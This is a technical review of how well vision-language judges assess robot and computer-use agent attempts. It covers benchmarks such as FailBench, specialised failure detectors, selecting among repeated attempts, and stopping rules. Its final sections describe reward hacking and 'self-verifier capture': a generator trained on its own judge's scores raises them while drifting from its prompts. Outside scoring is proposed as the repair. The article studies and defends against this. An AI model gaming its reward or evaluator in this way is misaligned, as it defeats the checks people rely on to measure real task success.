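Developers have mostly tested judges of robot attempts on recordings from a single project, often with staged failures. *FailBench*, released in September 2026, contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real and 2 simulated. According to its abstract, 75% of the failures happened naturally, but the counts for each source give about 72%. The 75% figure matches the share of all attempts, including successes, that come from sources with natural failures. In most of the other sources, someone staged the failures or altered a successful recording or its instruction.

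The team tested six general-purpose VLMs, two trained for robot work in general, and five trained specifically to detect robot failures. One source contains only failures, so the main result averages balanced accuracy over the other 13. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 77%, followed by the open model Gemma-4-31B with 75%. If successes and failures are equally common, a judge with 77% balanced accuracy is wrong on nearly one attempt in four.

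The average hides large differences between sources. These are five of them, in percent:

| What the robots do | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Average of all 13 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with staged grasping and placement errors | 90 | 95 | 72 |
| Moving items from one bin to another | 89 | 67 | 61 |
| Tasks set by evaluators at several labs | 72 | 70 | 62 |
| Many different skills, with a person steering the robot | 60 | 71 | 57 |
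| Assembling parts on a task board | 60 | 58 | 52 |

Some of these figures are based on few attempts. The bin-to-bin source has only 13 successes, so changing the verdict on one of them shifts balanced accuracy by almost 4 points.

The sources also define failure differently. In one set of kitchen tasks, a single abnormal frame makes the whole attempt a failure, even if the robot then recovers and finishes. In that case, a judge that correctly reports the task as done would be marked wrong. But the team also left out partial successes from several sources, which removes some of the hardest cases.

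Newer models have not clearly exceeded this level. Chen tested several on 459 attempts from eight other settings, where GPT-6.1 Sol reached a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, GPT-6 Astra 77.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 73.9%. They saw only four frames of each attempt, which may have lowered their scores. But they also saw four frames when they scored 92–93% on 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm, so accuracy depended far more on where the attempts came from than on which model judged them.

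### Motion is easier to see than contact

FailBench concludes that detectors are close to perfect when an object's visible motion decides the outcome, and close to chance when physical contact decides it. The measurements support the second claim. On the assembly board, where a part may be seated or slightly loose, no detector scored above 60% in the main comparison, although Gemma-4-31B reached 61% in a later run.

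The general contrast is less certain because it comes from reading a small share of the errors without a fixed protocol, and the team does not call it a measurement. In those samples, the judges usually noticed when a robot moved the wrong object, but missed slipped grasps and objects released in the wrong place. Yet the source with the highest scores consists of these same kinds of grasping and placement errors, staged by people. Staged mistakes may be more obvious, in which case the scores depend on how visible a failure is rather than on whether it involves contact.

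Judges also misuse evidence they have. In one attempt to put grapes in a box, the gripper never closed. The grapes seemed to be between its jaws from one camera, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B had all three views and accepted the attempt. In another attempt, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stayed empty in every later frame, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

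Four of the sources recorded force or sound, which might reveal whether two parts touched. The detectors received only the images and the instruction, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much those signals would help.

### Longer reasoning and closer views

Gemma-4-31B often raised the right doubt but accepted the attempt anyway. For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, its output raised the question of whether the toy was inside or only at the opening, left it unresolved, and passed the attempt. Gemini 3 Flash also missed many failures, rejecting 12 of 30 scripted household failures in the main comparison and 17 in a later run. Not all robot judges accept too many attempts, however, since two of the specialised detectors output "failure" most of the time.

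*FailBench* reports that more reasoning effort doesn't reduce the bias towards success, but the study didn't vary the effort. Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464. Hard attempts probably prompt longer reasoning, and the model might have done even worse on them with less, so the finding shows only that long reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Andrade and colleagues did compare reasoning settings in their study of web agents, and found that extended reasoning reduced over-acceptance but left much of it in place.

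Taking a majority vote of the three best detectors didn't help much either. The vote scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best detector alone. On the assembly board, the vote scored only 55%.

Cropping the video produced a similar gain without needing three judges:

1. A VLM sees the instruction and four frames from across the attempt, and draws a rectangle around the region that should settle the outcome. It doesn't know the outcome.
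2. A program crops the video from fixed cameras to that rectangle. Video from moving cameras, such as one on the robot's wrist, stays whole.
3. The judge answers the usual question from the cropped video.

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. The gain is listed as 2.4 points in the abstract and 2.3 in the main text because of rounding; the changes for the individual sources average about 2.35.

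Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. More than a third of the average gain came from one simulated source, where the score rose by 10.7 points. The gain across the 11 real sources was about 2.0 points, and the score on the assembly board remained below 60%.

Cropping seems to help by removing distractions rather than by adding detail. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge, it raised the mean from 76.8% to 78.7%. Blacking out everything outside the crop area did almost as well (78.4%), while enlarging the crop to the original frame size gave only 77.4%.

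### Why specialised detectors did worse

All five detectors trained for robot failures scored below the general models they started from. The table shows mean balanced accuracy in percent:

| Detector | Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5 | 61.9 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5 | 58.7 |
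| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.5 | 51.4 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 50.6 | 50.3 |

The differences for Guardian and FailSense are too small to mean anything, but the other three lost between 4 and 9 points.

Narrow training explains part of this. Guardian beat its starting model by 16 and 29 points on the two sources from its own project, but it trailed on the other eleven, scoring 59.6% against the starting model's 63.9%.

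RoboFAC-7B seems to have learned mainly to answer "failure". Its published accuracy was 80.6% on a test where 79.7% of the attempts had failed. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

Training on staged failures may be another cause. If a program makes the failures by altering successful recordings, a model can learn to recognise traces of the alteration and still miss an ordinary slipped grasp. This is plausible, but no experiment in the study tests it separately from other causes.

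Training on attempts from more sources doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate in new settings. Chen trained RoboJev on 52,598 attempts from many projects, including natural failures. Balanced accuracy rose from 88.1% to 95.2% on new attempts by the SO-101, a robot included in the training. In the eight settings outside its robot training, RoboJev scored 78.2%, slightly below its starting model's 79.4%.

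RoboJev's training included a penalty, applied to some of the data, for drifting from the starting model's answers. Transfer was worse without the penalty. AUROC, the ranking measure used above for image judges, was 0.900 for the starting model, 0.890 for RoboJev and 0.847 for a version trained without the penalty. These figures come from single training runs, but they fit the idea that specialised training can weaken a general skill.

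### RoboReward: failures made from successes

Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model that learns from them sees few failures. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made failures from the successful clips in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot, the clip is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and no success at all for "clean the pot on the stove".
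- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ends before the robot has finished.

Each example has a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 2 means a small but insufficient change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, 4 means only one minor requirement is unmet, and 5 means the robot met every requirement. Lee and colleagues used a VLM to check the artificial examples and discarded those whose score didn't fit. They also added natural successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which several labs test robots and people score the attempts.

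Specialised training improved RoboReward-8B's results on one test but not on two others. After training on 45,072 examples, the model was off by an average of 0.665 points on a test of 2,831 examples, compared with 0.892 for its starting model and 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, the best of the other models. On *FailBench*, however, training lowered its score from 67.5% to 61.9%, and on 100 clips from its own benchmark it tied with its starting model at 71%.

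A model can get closer to the right scores without getting better at separating successes from failures. For example, if an attempt deserves a 1, predicting 2 instead of 3 reduces the average error but doesn't change a yes-or-no verdict.

The RoboReward test also contains artificial failures made in the same way as the training examples. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller 4B model without artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole test but hardly changed on the RoboArena attempts (0.806 with them, 0.797 without). Lee and colleagues conclude that artificial failures are needed for broad coverage. They may be right, because without them the training data for most types of robot contained only successes. But these results provide no evidence that artificial failures help a judge recognise natural ones.

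To illustrate typical errors, Lee and colleagues used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. It made mistakes in both directions:

- A robot failed to grip a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. Its description of the video had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling.
- A robot opened the drawer, and the model gave it 2. Its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle.
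- A robot held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down, and the model gave it 5.

Lee and colleagues then used the scores as rewards to improve a real robot arm that had already learned from demonstrations. The table shows success rates over 20 trials, in percent:

| Source of the reward | Put the monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 5 | 10 |
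| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward-8B | 50 | 80 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |

RoboReward-8B was clearly the more useful of the two models, so a judge can be wrong fairly often and still help a robot learn. With only 20 trials, the size of the gap between RoboReward-8B and the human reward is uncertain, and on the drawer task the gap was two trials.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, had less success with RoboReward on three other real tasks. RoboReward had trouble distinguishing near-successes from successes, and the robot's success rate did not improve reliably. Liu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but one would expect a judge of this kind to have trouble with near-successes anyway.

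### Reading a probability instead of a verdict

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM without further training. It gives the VLM the video and a statement that the robot completes the task, then records the probability the VLM assigns to "True" as the next word. Repeating this for longer and longer portions of the video gives a curve of the robot's progress. Lin and colleagues' VQAScore uses a probability obtained in much the same way to score generated images.

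To detect success, TOPReward combines two numbers:

1. For each portion of the video, it subtracts the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". It averages this difference over the last three portions and subtracts the average over the first three.
2. For the whole video, a second prompt asks whether the robot completed the task, and TOPReward subtracts the log-probability of "No" from that of "Yes".

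It rescales each number using its own mean and spread across all the test attempts, then adds the two. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the sum had an AUROC of 0.965 on 279 attempts, 150 successful and 129 failed.

This figure can't be compared directly with the 77% from *FailBench*, because AUROC measures only whether successes rank above failures, while balanced accuracy also depends on the cut-off between them. When TOPReward paired successful videos with the right instruction, the average log-probability of "True" was −1.68, or a probability of about 19%. With a wrong instruction, it was −5.04, or about 0.6%. The two groups are far apart, but a cut-off of 50% would reject many of the successes.

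Using several sources makes it harder to choose a cut-off. Suppose a judge gives these scores at two labs:

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lab B | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Within each lab, the AUROC is a perfect 1. But a cut-off of 0.55 accepts every attempt at lab A and rejects every attempt at lab B, so balanced accuracy is 50% at both. A single cut-off can achieve at most 100% at one lab and 50% at the other, an average of 75%.

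A judge that does well on one test can do worse on another. Robometer-4B, a model trained to score robot attempts, had an AUROC of 0.930 on TOPReward's test. In Chen's evaluation for RoboJev, its AUROC was only 0.777 on attempts by the same family of low-cost arms. In the eight unfamiliar settings, its AUROC was 0.818, but its balanced accuracy was 59.8%. TOPReward's score of 0.965 comes from a single source and could also drop on another test.

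The method is also sensitive to prompt format. Chen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between predicted progress and frame order in successful videos. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 0.945 to 0.500 when they put the prompt in the model's usual chat format.

### Showing the judge a finished task

A judge may have trouble because it has no example of what the finished task should look like. Liu and colleagues therefore give it three images: the starting position, an example of success, and the frame to judge. In a simulated faucet task, its accuracy was 100% with the two reference images and 42% without them.

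The difference is large, but the test used only 20 images of one task. (An accuracy of 42% isn't possible on 20 images, so it is presumably an average over several runs.) In those images, the robot's arm was close to its position in the example of success. In another 20 images, where the arm was elsewhere, the judge recognised 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, which gives a Youden's J of zero.

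A reference wasn't enough in the GridWM-Judge tests either, where the judges also saw a successful run.

Because the arm's position matters so much, Liu and colleagues select which frame to judge. They train a video generator on three to five successful demonstrations to predict, from the first frame of each new attempt, what success would look like. Their system then gives the judge the frame that most resembles the predicted success. If no frame is similar enough, the system counts the attempt as a failure without calling the judge. On three simulated tasks, this method was more accurate than judging the last frame, where the arm may block the view, and needed fewer calls to the judge.

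However, the most promising frame may show a success that didn't last, such as when the robot puts an apple on a plate and then knocks it off. The final frame alone isn't enough either. In the eight unfamiliar settings, RoboJev's AUROC was 0.776 when it saw only the final frame from each camera and 0.890 when it saw ten frames from across the attempt.

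## Using verdicts to choose among attempts or to decide when to stop

An agent that fails a task may succeed on the next try. A system can use this by running several attempts and having a judge pick one, or by letting the agent continue until a judge accepts the result.

### What a yes-or-no judge can add

Suppose an agent makes several attempts at a task, a judge accepts or rejects each one, and the system keeps one of the accepted attempts at random. Let *p* be the agent's success rate, *s* the judge's success recall and *f* its failure recall. Of all attempts, a share *ps* are successes that the judge accepts, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) are failures that it accepts. The chosen attempt therefore succeeds with probability

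*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

This is the judge's precision. It doesn't depend on the number of attempts, although more attempts make it more likely that the judge accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this point about programs checked by unit tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved the complete formula, which multiplies the precision by the chance that the judge accepts at least one attempt.

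Take an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, and a judge with the recalls that Sun and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSReward:

- Full set (*s* = 0.975, *f* = 0.803): 0.2925 / (0.2925 + 0.1379) = 68%
- Hard set (*s* = 0.907, *f* = 0.455): 0.2721 / (0.2721 + 0.3815) = 42%

The next table shows how quickly success approaches these ceilings, in percent. It counts a task as failed if the judge rejects every attempt.

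| Attempts | Full-set recalls | Hard-set recalls | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 27 | 30 |
| 2 | 46 | 37 | 51 |
| 4 | 61 | 41 | 76 |
| 8 | 67 | 42 | 94 |
| No limit | 68 | 42 | 100 |

With the hard-set recalls, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first four attempts.

By the same formula, an acceptance multiplies the odds of success by *s* / (1 − *f*), which is about 4.9 with the full-set recalls and 1.7 with the hard-set ones. Recall on failures matters more than recall on successes. On the full set, accepting every success would raise the multiplier only to 5.1, while accepting half as many failures would double it.

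A strict judge can therefore be the better selector even if it is less accurate. GPT-5.2 was less accurate than Sonnet 4.6 on the full set, but its recalls of 73.0% for successes and 92.2% for failures give a ceiling of 80%. Because it rejects many successes, it needs more attempts to approach that ceiling. With four attempts it would reach 58%, slightly behind Sonnet's 61%, and with eight it would reach 74%, ahead of Sonnet's 67%. Strictness only helps if the judge can still tell successes from failures, and on the hard set GPT-5.2's ceiling is 36%.

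Iyengar found the same pattern when a language model checked patches written by software agents. With a single attempt, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a wrongly rejected patch had no replacement. It worked best to use no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

### Unequal tasks and repeated errors

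The ceiling assumes that all tasks are equally difficult, that attempts at a task are independent, and that the judge's errors are independent. The first assumption usually makes the ceiling too high. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, so its average is still 30%. With the full-set recalls, the ceiling is 88% on the first half and zero on the second, which averages to 44% instead of 68%.

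Real tasks can be almost this uneven. In the data Iyengar used, a small Llama model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Judging errors that repeat across attempts at the same task can do less harm than scattered errors, even when the judge's average failure recall is the same. Suppose the earlier agent, which succeeds 30% of the time on every task, has a judge that catches every failure on 80.3% of tasks and none on the rest. The judge's average failure recall is still 80.3%. With enough attempts, the system always succeeds on the first group of tasks, but it succeeds on only about 29% of the second, no better than with a single attempt. The average is 86%, compared with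 68% for scattered errors. Repeated errors make further attempts useless on the tasks where they occur, but they leave the judge reliable on the others. This advantage shrinks if the judge misses failures on the tasks that the agent already finds hardest.

Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillTV-Bench*, tested the same random-pick rule on stored attempts at 14 tasks. The judges read mostly logs and files, so this is a test of the selection rule and not of visual judging. A single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time. These are four of the judges, in percent:

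| Judge | Precision on single attempts | Success with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.8 | 29.5 |
| Agent that inspects the files | 26.6 | 33.9 |
| Same agent with refined instructions | 32.4 | 45.5 |

If all tasks were equally difficult and a judge were equally likely to err on each, the success rate with ten attempts could not exceed the judge's precision, except by chance. It exceeded the precision for every judge in the study, as one would expect if each judge's errors were concentrated on particular tasks. The refined instructions, which told the agent what to inspect and where, cut its wrong acceptances from 105 to 71.

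A majority vote of several judges and the agent without refined instructions both did better with five attempts than with ten. More attempts shouldn't lower success unless a judge tends to choose failed attempts over successful ones on some tasks, so the decline is due to either that or chance. Each figure is based on only 112 choices, from 14 tasks repeated eight times.

An agent's attempts at a task may also be alike. If it makes the same mistake every time, such as never sorting phone cases by price, ten attempts are little more likely to include a success than one. Iyengar's formula accounts for differences between tasks but not for near-duplicate attempts at the same task.

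Asking the judge several times about each attempt raises the ceiling on success only if it raises the ratio of *s*, the rate at which the judge accepts right attempts, to 1 − *f*, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. On graduate-level science questions, a majority of nine verdicts from a pool of language models accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than a single verdict, and success with 64 attempts rose by 4.8 points. On mathematics problems, voting increased acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by 3%, so it didn't help.

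### When a wrong result has a cost

So far, a wrong result has counted the same as no result, but for a purchase or a sent email it is usually worse. At a ceiling of 68%, using an accepted attempt is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong result is less than about 2.1 times the benefit of a right one. At 42%, that limit falls to about 0.7 times the benefit.

In the simple model, the best number of attempts would then be either zero or as many as the budget allows. Stroebl and colleagues found that when they penalized wrong programs, the best number was in between, often below ten, even if computing was free. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, so the solutions that finally pass are more often wrong.

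The ceiling also limits how far retrying can help a weak agent catch up with a strong one. If the judge's precision on the weak agent's attempts is 42%, a stronger agent that succeeds on half of its first attempts will outperform the weak agent no matter how many times the weak agent tries.

### Behavior Judge: comparing accounts of what changed

A selector doesn't need to accept or reject attempts one at a time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, present Behavior Judge, which compares all the attempts and picks the best:

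1. For every action, a VLM receives the screenshot before it, the action itself, and a screenshot taken three seconds afterwards. For clicks and drags, the system marks the pointer's position and adds an enlarged view of the area around it.
2. The VLM writes down what changed. A click on "Save" that did nothing should therefore appear as a click that did nothing, even if the agent believed it had saved the file.
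3. These facts, together with the first and last screenshots, form a short account of the attempt.
4. A VLM reads the accounts of all the attempts side by side, cites the facts that distinguish them, and chooses one.

Wrong acceptances limit how well a yes-or-no judge can choose among attempts. Comparing the attempts removes that limit, because the judge can still rank two that would both pass. But comparison can pick a successful attempt only if there is one, and it doesn't tell the user whether the winner is good enough.

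With GPT-5 as both agent and judge, success on 361 OSWorld tasks rose as follows:

| Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 62.6% |
| 2 | 64.7% |
| 3 | 66.1% |
| 4 | 68.0% |
| 5 | 66.9% |
| 10 | 69.9% |

The dip at five attempts is about four tasks, and elsewhere the paper gives 66.5% for four attempts, so differences of a point or two mean little. The weaker GPT-5 Mini gained more, rising from 49.8% to 60.2% with ten attempts. Five attempts each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the best result, 72.6%. The paper says this surpasses human performance on OSWorld (72.36%), but the difference is less than one task.

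The 7.3-point improvement required ten GPT-5 attempts per task, which cost about $7.20 before any judging, compared with an average of $0.72 for one attempt. Judging cost much less than the attempts, so it makes sense to pair a cheap agent with a better judge. An agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-30B succeeded 33.3% of the time alone, 40.9% when the same model also wrote and compared the accounts, and 51.5% when GPT-5 did both. Using GPT-5 only for the comparison gave 49.4%, and using it only for the accounts gave 44.7%, so most of the benefit of using GPT-5 came from better comparison.

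### Side-by-side comparison against separate scores

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also adapted WebJudge, which judges each run on its own, using that run's most relevant screenshots. Their version scored every attempt from 1 to 5 and kept the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. With ten GPT-5 Mini attempts, it reached 50.4%, barely above the 49.8% average of a single attempt, while Behavior Judge reached 60.2%.

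Behavior Judge and WebJudge differ in the evidence they use as well as in how they choose. When a model compared the ten attempts side by side using only five screenshots of each, it reached 56.0%. Side-by-side comparison therefore probably explains more than half of Behavior Judge's advantage over WebJudge, and the written accounts explain the rest. Separate descriptions of each screenshot did hardly better than the screenshots, at 56.8%, so it seems to matter that the written accounts describe changes.

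A five-point scale also leaves many ties among ten attempts, especially if the judge tends to give high scores, and breaking them at random adds no information. A finer scale or a second round of judging for tied attempts might have made WebJudge more competitive.

### The distance to a perfect selector

A perfect selector would succeed whenever any attempt did. With four GPT-5 attempts, it would have reached 74.7%, while Behavior Judge reached 66.5%. The judge gained about 4 of the 12 points that perfect selection would have added to a single attempt's result. Making the set more varied, by replacing two of the GPT-5 attempts with attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of tasks with at least one success to 78.0%, but Behavior Judge's result rose only to 66.7%.

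When the judge chose among ten GPT-5 attempts at each task, its choice mattered only on the 159 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. It chose a successful attempt on 78.4% of these. The published figures imply that a random choice would have succeeded on about 61% of them. They also imply that a perfect selector would have succeeded on about 80% of all 361 tasks, compared with 69.9% for the judge.

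Some of the judge's apparent errors were marking errors by the scripts. After people rechecked the 35 tasks on which the judge seemed to have chosen wrongly, its score rose from 78.4% to 92.8%. But they didn't recheck the choices that the scripts had marked as correct, so the correction could only raise the judge's score, and the same procedure would also have raised a random selector's score.

Twelve errors remained. In eight, the written account was wrong. In one of these, the VLM missed a minus sign and reported a photo's vibrancy as 17 instead of −17. In the other four, an agent had made the change with code and then spoiled it by clicking through the menus. The judge chose these attempts because they left a longer and more convincing account than attempts where the code did everything in one step.

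Three attempts per task also raised success from 50.2% to 56.6% on a set of Windows tasks and from 68.1% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld. The method needs independent attempts from the same starting point, which copies of a virtual machine can provide. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that shared online accounts break this condition. For example, ten attempts to buy a phone case through one account could leave ten cases in the cart.

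### Stopping at the right moment

If the attempts can run one after another, a system can stop at the first one the judge accepts. Under the assumptions above, that attempt is as likely to be right as one picked at random from all accepted attempts. In simulations based on programming tasks, Iyengar found that stopping this way kept success about the same and used 5–25% less of the budget.

A robot usually has only one kitchen to work in, so its judge has to decide during the attempt whether a step is finished. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, studied a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. A VLM plans the task and gives short commands, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and a second model moves the robot's arms. The system needs a rule for when to return control to the planner. The table shows success rates in simulation for three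 rules, in percent, with 1,000 trials behind each figure:

| When the planner takes over | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a success detector reports that the command is done | 74.7 | 57.4 | 80.9 |
| Every 8 seconds | 75.8 | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| After a time the planner estimated in advance | 72.2 | 43.5 | 72.3 |

The detector helped when the robot had to carry out several commands or work out what an instruction meant (e.g. "put the sourest fruit in the bowl"). The detector was a VLM that also received the simulator's data on which objects were touching, so these figures show what a very good detector can do.

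Hu and colleagues then corrupted its answers to find out how much accuracy matters. In separate tests, they made it report success too early (false positives) or miss a success (false negatives), with error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false positives drastically reduced the robot's success rate, while false negatives reduced it only moderately. A false positive probably makes the planner move on to the next command while the banana is still on the table, whereas a false negative makes the robot spend a little longer on a command it has already completed.

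Hu and colleagues caution that the errors they injected were independent from one moment to the next. A detector that randomly misses a success at half of its checks will miss it four times in a row only about 6% of the time. If it misses the success because the gripper blocks the camera, it may keep missing it until time runs out.

Independence could also exaggerate the harm from false positives, though the study doesn't discuss this. If a detector wrongly reports success in 30% of checks and its errors are independent, it has a 76% chance of doing so at least once in four checks. If the same errors were concentrated in a few confusing scenes, they would interrupt fewer commands. The experiment is good evidence that a somewhat inaccurate detector can still be useful, but weaker evidence about the relative harm of the two errors on a real robot.

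### A second try with the judge's feedback

*Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested VLM feedback on three computer-use agents, using 1,260 tasks in 42 built-in macOS applications. A VLM received the task and the final screenshot, and if it judged the task unfinished, the agent received its reasons and made one more attempt from where it had stopped. The five VLMs matched human labels 52% to 73% of the time, depending on the judge and the agent. Feedback raised the agents' success rates by a relative 27% on average, which would take a 40% success rate to about 51%.

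It is surprising that such inaccurate judges helped so much, but part of the gain may come simply from trying again. Sumyk and Kosovan report no comparison with agents that got a second attempt without feedback. Let *r* be the chance that a second attempt repairs a failure, and *d* the chance that it spoils a success. If the judge sends back everything it rejects, the final success rate is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*fr* − *p*(1 − *s*)*d*

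Suppose *p* and *r* are both 40%. The next table compares ways of deciding which runs to send back, in percent:

| Which runs get a second attempt | Retrying spoils 10% of successes | Retrying spoils 70% of successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Half, chosen by coin flip | 50 | 38 |
| Those rejected by a judge with both recalls at 73% | 56 | 50 |
| All | 60 | 36 |

If a second attempt rarely does damage, choosing which runs to retry by coin flip produces a relative gain of 25%, nearly the gain in the macOS study, and retrying every run works best. The judge's accuracy matters when retrying often spoils finished work, as it did in Pan and colleagues' preliminary study. To separate the value of the verdict from the value of a second try, researchers could send back the same number of runs at random, with only a request to check the work again.

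## Training a model on a judge's verdicts

Training a model on a judge's verdicts changes the outputs the judge has to assess, whereas selection only picks from what the model already produces. A judge that is accurate on ordinary outputs can fail on the outputs that training produces.

Suppose an image generator draws "a green suitcase to the left of a dog" correctly 70% of the time. The judge accepts 95% of the correct images and rejects all the wrong ones except those with the suitcase in front of the dog, which make up 1% of all images. The judge's accuracy is therefore 95.5%.

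In reinforcement learning, the generator makes several images for each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct image earns 0.95 on average, while an image with the suitcase in front of the dog earns 1. With enough training, the generator could end up putting the suitcase in front of the dog every time, and the judge would accept every image even though all of them were wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen even if the generator has no information about the judge, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

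### A generator that scores its own images

Some image generators can also answer questions about images, so they can supply their own reward. The network generates an image, then is scored on how likely it is to answer "Yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt, much as in Lin and colleagues' VQAScore. This takes little computation because the network can score its internal representation of the image without rendering the picture or running a second model.

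*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, October 2026) shows how training on a judge's verdicts can go wrong. In self-verifier capture, the generator's score for its own images rises while outside scorers rate them lower. The paper used three separate models that predict human preferences as outside scorers.

They trained a generator called Scale-RAE in four conditions, which combined two choices:

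- **What the judge measures.** A *semantic* judge scores whether the image matches the prompt. A *denoising* judge adds noise to the image and scores how well the generator can remove it, which says little about the content.
- **Whether the judge changes.** A *frozen* judge keeps its original weights. A *shared* judge uses the weights in training, so each update to the generator also alters the judge.

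Training updated the same parts of the generator in all four conditions. It never adjusted the shared judge to give higher scores, so that judge changed only as a side effect. In the results, a diversity of 1 means that the images for a prompt vary as much as they did before training:

| Judge | Weights | Change in GenEval score (points) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
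| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

Since the frozen semantic judge couldn't change, the 7.6-point loss on GenEval must come from errors the judge made before training. The denoising judge made the images less varied but barely affected GenEval, so self-scoring alone doesn't explain the loss. GenEval has errors of its own, but scores also fell on DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts. They dropped by 3.0 points with the frozen semantic judge and 3.9 with the shared one.

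The images stayed coherent but departed from the prompt. In one, a cat turned away from the window to face the viewer, and in another, a white truck became a van. The images were still typical of the original generator's output by a likelihood measure, so a filter for broken or unusual pictures would have missed the problem. The outside scorers' ratings still fell under a penalty for moving away from the original generator, when that penalty was weak enough to allow learning.

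Sharing weights also damaged the judge. Before training, Chen and Pan assembled 300 prompts, each with one good and one bad image. The judge's AUROC on these pairs, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.812 to a median of 0.630 across five training runs. It fell furthest, to 0.585, when the bad image was a near miss. This drop in AUROC is better evidence of damage than the 1.8-point difference in GenEval scores between the shared and frozen judges, which is not much larger than the variation between runs.

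### A frozen judge goes stale

Freezing the judge prevents this damage, but the judge can still become outdated. During training, the frozen judge's correlation with the outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18 on the generator's current images. Its AUROC on the 300 fixed pairs stayed at 0.812 because neither the judge nor the pairs had changed, so repeating the original test would not have revealed the problem. GenEval's detector came to agree less with human judgment over several years as new generators appeared, whereas this judge became outdated within one training run.

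Some of the fall may be a statistical effect of the images' scores becoming more alike, as with the strongest generator in Sani and colleagues' study. The outside scorers are models that make errors too, so the 0.18 measures their disagreement with the judge, not the judge's error rate. But neither point explains why the benchmark scores fell.

Updating the judge on its own verdicts, which included its mistakes, didn't help for long. Chen and Pan did this after every 2,000 training steps, using the generator's current images. Agreement with the outside scorers recovered each time, but the peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth.

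### Scoring one image in sixteen from outside

Chen and Pan's repair keeps the cheap self-scoring and adds occasional outside scores:

1. The judge changes with the generator for the first 250 steps, and then the system freezes it.
2. The frozen judge scores each image at four noise levels, including none, and adds up the scores. An image must therefore match the prompt even when partly obscured.
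3. A second copy of the judge continues to change with the generator and serves as an alarm. When its scores move unusually far from the frozen judge's, the outside scorers rate three of the twelve images for that prompt. The system picks the three whose scores have risen most relative to the frozen judge's.
4. The outside ratings replace the judge's scores for those three images, and the system uses the differences to correct the scores of the other nine.

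With a budget of one image in sixteen, the alarm goes off at about one step in four. The next table gives GenEval scores in percent for Scale-RAE and for Show-o2, a stronger generator with a different design:

| Source of the reward | Images scored from outside | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 49.5 | 73.0 |
| Judge frozen after 250 steps | None | 44.9 | 69.4 |
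| The three outside scorers | All | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked about the prompt | All | 56.0 | 76.8 |
| Frozen judge with simple outside scoring | 1/16 | 54.4 | 75.5 |
| Full method | 1/16 | 60.2 | 79.2 |
| Full method | 1/32 | 57.5 | 77.4 |

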